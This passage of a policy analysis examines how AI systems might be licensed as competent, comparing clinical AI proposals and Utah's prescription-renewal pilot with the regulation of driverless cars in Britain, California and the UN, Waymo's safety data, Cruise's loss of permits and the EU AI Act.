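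In that stage the AI would treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. At 20 patients a day, it would take 150 working days to collect the 3,000 cases needed to rule out an error rate of 0.1%. Clinics that want autonomous AI because they have almost no doctors would struggle to find clinicians to review those cases.

A successful system would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years and come with continuous monitoring.

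Under the proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund the office, medical organisations would help to set its benchmarks, and its certification would bind the states. States would keep their powers over supervision, scope of practice and insurance coverage. Bergman contrasts this with the federal government's voluntary review of powerful models before release, which he thinks applies at the wrong level for medicine because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". For example, a hospital could safely use a model to draft letters, but using the same model to choose doses could be dangerous.

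### The bills before Congress and the states

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 is a much shorter federal proposal, which Congress has not passed. It would let an AI system prescribe drugs without a person's approval if the FDA had authorised the system as a device and the state had authorised it to prescribe. The FDA and the state could each block a system, which is a real safeguard, but the bill sets no examination, supervised period or error limit of its own. It would rely on the same device process that Bressman and his co-authors consider unsuited to general models.

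*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a far more detailed model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. It would regulate clinical services but leave companies free to develop AI models and run them privately. A company would need a licence for any service in which AI acts without human supervision, and for many in which it is supervised.

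Each licence would have a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers systems that the FDA has authorised, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. The levels run as follows:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, although the company has chosen to get one |
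| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Acts under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | Acts without routine human supervision |

An AI service that chose diabetes drugs by itself, without FDA clearance, would need a Class A licence at level L3. No level would allow the AI to prescribe controlled substances.

A new licence would normally be provisional for at least two years, during which the state could limit where the service operates and how many patients it treats. To get a full licence, the service would have to perform at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same or a similar specialty. This sounds stricter than matching an average provider, but few hospitals know how often prudent providers make mistakes, so the state would have to measure that first.

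The limits on provisional licences also have a large exception. Patients with a severe illness or several chronic ones could use the service despite the limits on location and numbers if they had a doctor's referral or attestation. This could help people with few other options, but it could also bring in the patients for whom errors are most dangerous while the state was still learning how often the system makes them.

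The model act sets deadlines to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. The state would have 30 days to check that the application was complete and another 90 days to decide, with a 30-day extension for some ethical reviews. If the state missed the deadline, a company that swore it had met the minimum requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. In that time, a service with 1,000 patients a day could treat 90,000 people without a regulator's approval, so patients would bear the risk if the agency were understaffed.

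The act also makes new restrictions hard to adopt. An advisory board of four clinicians, four experts in fields such as technology and ethics, and one member of the public would have to approve them by a two-thirds vote (six of nine). The four experts could therefore block a stricter safety benchmark even if every clinician and the public member supported it. The state would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients. These requirements apply to general rules, and the state licensing director could still suspend or revoke a single company's licence without the board's approval.

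ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is nearly the same bill, with the same classes, levels and two-thirds vote, so the two texts are better evidence of one campaign than of two groups reaching the same conclusion. ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, is an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. It posted the text as a draft submitted by a member, which becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on its board approve it. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have also introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

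| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who could withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and co-authors | A federal digital board, or the FDA before sale | The digital board or state medical boards; hospitals for local use |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new federal office, with medical organisations | Probably the federal office, by refusing renewal; states would enforce their own limits |
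| Healthy Technology Act | The FDA and the state | Either one |
| Cicero and ALEC | The state licensing director, with a two-thirds vote for new restrictions | The director |

### Utah's four-dollar prescription renewals

Utah's pilot applies some of these ideas. Under a state programme called a regulatory sandbox, officials agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic, a telehealth company, while it tests its AI. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, pays $4 and chooses a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, asks about her health, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to one of Doctronic's doctors.

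The list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. It leaves out controlled substances and injections. The AI can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI then works alone, except on cases that must go to a clinician under its own rules. By the rule of three, if the first 250 requests contained no dangerous errors, the rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. If all 1,250 contained none, it could still be as high as 0.24%. A rate of 0.24% may be good enough for a mild skin cream, but it is high for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

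The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or begun taking a drug that interacts with the first. Most of its members signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every decision. The board had no part in the planning, and its chair, Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also called for a suspension.

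Much of the dispute concerns what patient information the AI has. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney tests or her doctor's notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that many renewals approved by humans rely on equally little information. Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often approve requests with little individual review. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record could exclude the people who most need easier renewals.

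This comparison is reasonable, but the office admitted that it is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if a patient refused both.

The same memorandum suggests that the medical boards' concerns were partly right. After members of the boards of medicine and pharmacy commented publicly, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and others of its type. It also proposed asking about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. For patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, it proposed a blood test, though it had said that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.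 Some doctors would have pointed out these problems before the launch if the state had asked its own board.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied any liability for malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would usually be $200. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, but the office wanted the state to remove both provisions for the pilot.

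### How often doctors agreed with Doctronic

In the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the rest. They thought that 31% of the referrals were too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, these rates give:

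| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

The 65 cases in the top row matter most for safety because the AI would have renewed a drug that a doctor wanted to look into first. Most may have been harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards protected ordinary users.

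Doctronic has published higher figures. It told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care cases, not renewals (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). It has since claimed 97% agreement in the pilot. All these figures measure agreement with doctors, and in the five-month results those doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. A better test would give the reviewers the full medical record, or track patients' outcomes for several months.

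By the end of September the service had received 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That figure doesn't distinguish between requests the AI left uncompleted out of caution, requests for drugs not on the list, and requests that patients abandoned. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. In 13 of the renewals they examined, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That is about 2% if they examined 600 renewals, or 6.5% if they examined 200. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot has so far provided little evidence about AI working alone.

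On 5 October, Utah expanded the programme anyway, announcing three more pilots, each under a 12-month agreement. August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, Expect Fitness will plan physiotherapy for pelvic conditions, and Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, including by issuing first prescriptions. Clinicians will review the AI's decisions at the start of each pilot. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also recruited independent evaluators and signed agreements with its two largest health systems. The state seems to have learned from the criticism, because August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms than Doctronic's and provides better access to medical records.

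It isn't settled whether any of this is legal under federal law. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the system is a device that needs FDA permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). It still could, because a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Cicero act has the same weakness, since it would classify autonomous AI as a clinical service rather than a device, and a state's classification doesn't bind the FDA.

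### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The evidence is better for AI that advises clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a primary care chain. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others did not. The tool checked their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible serious mistake. The clinician always made the decision.

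Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a study of this size could miss a benefit to the few who are seriously ill.

Penda had to coach its clinicians to get these results, because at first they left many red warnings unresolved. A hospital that installed the same software without coaching might see less benefit, which is another argument for local testing. OpenAI helped to run the study and has an interest in the result, but the reviewers were independent and the sample was large.

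The study supports using AI as a second reader, but it doesn't show that the same model could run a clinic alone. Clinicians could reject bad advice, and only they could examine the patient. Under the Cicero act, a tool like AI Consult would generally need no licence, because a licensed clinician keeps control. Good results from advisory tools are therefore weak evidence for granting an L3 licence.

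### Judgement and accountability

Some doctors object to licensing software at all. A doctor's licence allows her to handle cases that nobody foresaw, because the state trusts her to recognise when a case is beyond her competence. Unlike software, she can also lose her livelihood if she is careless.

The proposals avoid part of this problem by granting much narrower licences. A system licensed to renew prescriptions for 190 drugs doesn't need a doctor's general judgement, provided that it passes unusual cases to a person. But recognising an unusual case takes both judgement and information. In a critique of the Utah pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A licensing test should therefore include cases in which the important fact is missing and the system should ask for it.

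Jaiswal and colleagues also point out that a patient harmed by a doctor's renewal can identify the doctor, the board and the insurer. With an automated renewal, responsibility could lie with the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. The Cicero act deals well with some of this uncertainty. It would recognise a provider–patient relationship and require the company, which has money and a reputation to lose even if its software doesn't, to hold the licence, name a responsible official and a medical director, and carry insurance.

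The amounts may be too small, though. As an example, the act suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, to be adjusted for the number of patients. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, while a faulty update can harm everyone who uses the system that week. If it injured 300 people, $3 million would come to $10,000 each. The act would also limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence.

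The scale of an AI service also makes it harder to punish. Suspending a doctor disrupts care for perhaps 2,000 patients, but suspending a statewide AI service could leave hundreds of thousands without a provider, so a regulator might hesitate to do it. The Cicero act requires each company to plan for closure and to transfer patients' records within 72 hours. That would protect the records, but patients would still need someone else to treat them.

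### Who should sit on the board, and how many boards?

Supporters of AI services worry that doctors would use licensing to keep out competitors. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) describes the dispute in Utah this way. Some suspicion of professional boards is justified. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

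But an objection can be right even if the person making it has an interest in the outcome. Members of the boards raised the concerns about flecainide and clot-preventing drugs, and the state's own experts then recommended changes. When ABC News reported on the pilot in July, the panel overseeing the pilot had five AI specialists and no doctors. A board could include clinicians without giving them a veto, and could publish its pass mark before anyone applied. Members would then find it harder to fail a system just because it competes with them. The Cicero act goes too far the other way, because it lets a minority of the board block a safety rule that most members support.

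The other practical worry is duplication. If each of the 50 states required its own trial of 3,000 sessions at $20 each, testing one version of a system would cost $3 million instead of $60,000. To avoid this, Bressman and his co-authors would have the FDA assess each system once, while Bergman and his co-authors would make a federal certificate valid in every state. Both solutions require the federal government to act, and the FDA has so far stayed out of the Utah dispute.

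The Cicero act relies on states recognising each other's licences, which they could do without Congress. A state would have to accept a company licensed elsewhere unless it could show, for example, that the other state's rules protected patients much less well. This saves work, but it gives companies a reason to apply first in the state with the easiest test. States could reduce that risk by agreeing on one test and sharing the results, while each decided how much supervision its own clinics needed. The gaps listed in *AI in Clinical Medicine*, Utah's slides for a medical-board work group, include the lack of any framework for competency or scope and the lack of standard reporting for near misses. A common form for reporting near misses would be an easy place to start, since it requires neither a new licence nor agreement on a pass mark.

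## How are driverless cars judged competent to drive?

Governments have gone further in licensing AI to drive than to do any other job. Passengers in several American and Chinese cities ride in taxis with nobody at the wheel. California issues permits for such cars, Britain has passed a detailed law on them, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for them. Records of tens of millions of driverless miles can also be compared with human driving.

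### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to step in immediately, so a system whose driver must stay alert doesn't qualify. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence. The result depends on place and conditions, so a car might pass for city streets in daylight but fail for country lanes in snow.

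The transport secretary must publish a statement of the principles for judging whether driverless cars are safe. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft statement, explains the choice of this standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. People who responded to the Commissions agreed only that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general.

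The department prefers the careful driver to the average one because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined one measurably, and that exceeding the UN rules could delay cars that would save lives. But the department has no measurable definition of "careful and competent" either, which weakens its first reason.

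The draft sets out ten principles for how such a driver behaves, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, taking care around vulnerable road users and staying within the car's own limits. The principles resemble a driving examiner's marking sheet, and government testers have adapted the framework that examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of the model driver for automated lane-keeping systems, as someone good enough to enter training as an examiner.

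The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to prove such a figure, local police records are sometimes unreliable, and crash data only become available after the decision to authorise a car. These are good reasons, since proving a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. But a test of behaviour also has a weakness, because a car could steer smoothly and signal correctly throughout and still fail to recognise a rare hazard.

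Two examiners could also disagree about whether a car had responded to a hazard "proactively". *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a response from the technology trade association techUK, supports the focus on behaviour but asks for more guidance on applying it. Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that telling cars to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to express. Both complaints suggest that the draft isn't yet specific enough for examiners to judge cars consistently.

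### The company that answers for the car

Each authorisation under the Act will specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take over. If the car signals that person to take control, it must give her enough time to do so and remain safe if she doesn't respond. She is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

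Responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", a reputable and financially sound company that must ensure the car continues to meet the test. The government can also license an operator to deal with problems on the road during journeys with no user-in-charge. A public register will list the company responsible for each authorised car.

The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach, and a single traffic infraction is enough to justify action. It can also narrow the authorisation, fine the company, or order it to correct a fault or compensate people. The government must report every year on how the cars are performing.

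Under the toughest provisions, a company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds safety information it must provide, commits a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind later kills or seriously injures someone. A person the company nominated as responsible for the information is also guilty, unless that person took all reasonable precautions.

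### Where Britain had got to by late 2026

Nobody has yet received one of these authorisations, because that part of the Act was not in force in June 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. The government aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

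One protection will arrive sooner, on 7 January 2027. From then, companies may not market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it has official approval as a self-driving vehicle, as Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains. Without this rule, owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance might believe they can stop watching the road.

Meanwhile, the government is running a pilot scheme. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. They also need approval for the vehicle and an exemption from some rules on its construction and use. In London, the transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), must also consent.

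Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found that by 4 September no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, had begun selling rides the day before under ordinary private-hire licences. These require a licensed human driver who is ready to intervene and remains legally responsible. A week later, Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed the delay on technical problems and on disputes within Transport for London and City Hall.

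The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should eventually issue the permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's roads. Britain's lower road death rate is a reason to share that doubt. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or roughly 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is less than half the American rate. A car that is safer than the average driver in Phoenix might therefore not be safer than the average driver in London. The draft safety principles address this by calling for comparisons with unimpaired British drivers in similar places.

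### California's permits and Washington's recalls

California releases driverless cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy them. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The rules also require companies to submit safety cases and lift a ban on autonomous vehicles over about 10,000 pounds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

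The mileage requirement can expose serious faults, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver has a 91% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance. The stages are valuable mainly because they limit how many people a bad system can endanger before someone notices.

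Since July 2026, California police have been able to ticket a car with no driver by issuing a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", to which the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)). Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks keeping a record of violations may be enough to improve its behaviour, but that what matters is what happens afterwards.

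The United States has no federal driving test for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The agency can investigate a defect and order a recall, but it doesn't approve cars before sale, and none of its standards measures how well software drives. A driverless car is both a vehicle, which the federal government has traditionally regulated, and a driver, which states have traditionally licensed.

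Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and have had five since June 2025. The reports supply much of the evidence on how safe the cars are, but the reporting requirement doesn't set a pass mark.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It passed matching texts under two international agreements because each has different member countries. Under the older agreement, from 1958, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take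 effect in January 2027, and that the United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement.

The UN standard requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is almost the same as Britain's standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can avoid pedestrians at night, give the range of its sensors, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and road tests. An examiner would look for gaps, such as a lack of tests with people in dark clothing.

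This approach can work for very different designs, but it depends on examiners who can find what the manufacturer has overlooked. The rules also require manufacturers to have a system for managing safety and to monitor their vehicles after sale, which gives the authorities another chance to find a mistake. Mutual recognition could tempt companies to apply in the most lenient country. Britain's authorisation would be a further check, in addition to the technical approval.

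### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

The best evidence on performance comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) examined the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the rate of crashes reported to NHTSA with the rate for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

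Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. The largest overall gain was at intersections, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

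The figure for serious injuries is much less certain because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 13 and Waymo had two, the reduction would be 85%, but the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 98%.

A second study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had, with two injury claims instead of about 26. Claims are a useful check on crash reports because injured people have a reason to file them whether or not the company reports the crash.

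Waymo has since published figures on its own website for 127 million miles up to September 2025. They show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind than human drivers would have. Even that distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, since average American drivers would cause only one or two over it.

Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, and the company supplied the mileage, so independent replication would be valuable. The cars drove mainly in warm cities and had done little freeway driving. The human benchmark for injury crashes includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that estimate, an 80% reduction would fall to about 71%, which is still large.

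The choice of comparison driver matters more for British regulators, because these studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers rather than careful ones. If careful drivers have half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's 85% reduction becomes 70%, but at the cautious end of the interval in the example above, its rate would be about 11% higher than the careful driver's. There is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver in the cities where it operates, and good evidence that it is safer than a careful driver for injuries in general, though this is less certain for the worst crashes.

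Waymo has also tested its system against a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. The system avoided 75% of the crashes, and the model driver avoided 62.5%. This comparison is closer to Britain's standard, but Waymo built both the simulation and the model driver. None of these results applies to other companies' cars, which use different software.

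### The school buses of Austin

Crash statistics can also miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. Five came after the company said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars by sending them a software update. It had recalled about 1,200 earlier that year because they could hit gates and chains.

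No child was hurt when driverless cars in Austin passed school buses with their stop signs out, so these cases barely affected the injury figures. But an examiner would fail a learner who did the same, which is a good argument for Britain's decision to judge behaviour as well as crashes.

The case also shows why a regulator needs milder options than suspension. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes, taking them all off the road would send passengers back to more dangerous drivers. The Austin district asked for a narrower limit, that Waymo stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving. The British Act would let the government impose such a limit by changing where and when the car may drive itself.

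### How Cruise lost its permits

The most important test of enforcement involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

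Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Senior staff already knew about the dragging but did not point it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

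The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

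Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines, although high costs and competition also contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

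Enforcement worked in the end, but for 22 days Cruise kept running cars that could have made the same mistake. The DMV depended on the company to show it what had happened, and discovered the omission only because a second regulator had better information. A rule requiring companies to send complete video and sensor records automatically after every serious crash would have left less to the judgement of Cruise's staff. It would also make the crash data behind studies of Waymo and other companies more trustworthy.

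Britain's Act would allow much harsher punishment. If the law had required Cruise to report the whole incident, a responsible individual could have faced up to five years in prison for leaving out the dragging. The 14-year maximum probably would not have applied, because the woman was injured before the omission. It would have applied if Cruise had hidden the fault and another of its cars had then dragged someone else.

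### What other jobs lack

Four features make driving comparatively easy to license. A regulator can limit the task by restricting a car to certain streets and weather. Most serious harm is visible and countable. Police and insurers have long recorded how often human drivers crash, which provides a baseline. And each robotaxi belongs to a fleet whose operator the authorities can find.

| Job for an AI system | Limited task? | Countable harm? | Human baseline? | Identifiable operator? |
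|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Yes, by area and conditions | Yes, mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Renewing prescriptions | Yes, by a list of drugs | Partly, since harm may appear months later | Weak | Yes |
| Ranking job applicants | Fairly | Rarely, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done | Weak | Yes, usually the employer |
| Giving legal advice | Only if the service covers a narrow area of law | Partly, since clients may not recognise bad advice | Weak | Not always |
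| Answering any question put to a chatbot | No | Rarely | None for the whole job | Not if people run their own copies |

A car can also usually slow down and stop when it can't handle a situation. That isn't always safe, as Cruise's attempt to pull over showed, but few other jobs have such a simple fallback. An AI lawyer that stops responding on the day of a filing deadline may lose the case. Unlicensed cars are also easier to catch than unlicensed legal advice, because cars have number plates and drive in public, while someone can give legal advice in a private chat.

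Even with these advantages, progress has been slow. The Law Commissions published their final recommendations in January 2022, and if Britain keeps to its timetable, the full system will be in place more than five years later.

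## Who could enforce competency standards in other fields?

Transport agencies regulated cars and drivers long before cars could drive themselves. Few other jobs have an agency that knows both the work and the machine, so a government that wanted competency standards for AI in hiring, lending, law or counselling would first have to decide who should apply them. There are four main candidates:

| Enforcer | Main powers | Expertise | Who pays | Weak point |
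|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Inspects companies, orders changes, bans products | Knows the industry but may lack AI specialists | Taxpayers or the industry | Covers only its own industry |
| Professional board | Licenses people, investigates complaints, suspends licences | Knows the job but rarely the software | Licence holders | Members may compete with the AI |
| Private verifier licensed by the state | Tests systems, refuses or withdraws certificates | Can hire AI specialists | Usually the company it tests | Needs to keep its clients |
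| Court | Awards compensation, orders a company to stop, makes it hand over documents | Learns from expert witnesses in each case | The parties and taxpayers | Usually acts only after someone can prove harm |

Sector regulators can often start with powers they already have. In 2011, for example, American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have their statistical models checked by people who hadn't built them, to compare the models' forecasts with what happened, and to keep monitoring the results. That guidance contains much of a competency standard.

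Professional boards are most useful when a licensed person uses the AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers are already responsible for what they file, so the court didn't need a rule about AI. A board could discipline an accountant in the same way for relying on a bad tool. Boards have much less power over a company that sells advice directly to the public and employs no licensed professionals.

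Courts can also act without an AI law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including fees, after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. But lawsuits work badly when many people each lose a little. If bad advice cost 100,000 people $50 each, the total harm would be $5 million, yet hardly anyone would sue over $50.

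### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union has made the broadest attempt to regulate AI by how it is used. The AI Act has a training-compute threshold, but its separate rules for high-risk uses apply regardless of how much compute a model took to train. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The high-risk rules also cover AI in products that need an outside safety check under existing EU law, such as many medical devices.

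A listed system can be exempt from the rules if it only does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, and doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider judges whether its system qualifies and has to document that judgement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider has to declare in the instructions. These rules require evidence of competence, but the Act sets no numerical pass mark. If a company declares that its software ranks job applicants correctly 85% of the time, the Act doesn't settle whether 85% is good enough.

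Before selling a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed recognised standards in full, and AI in regulated products goes through the existing checks for those products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

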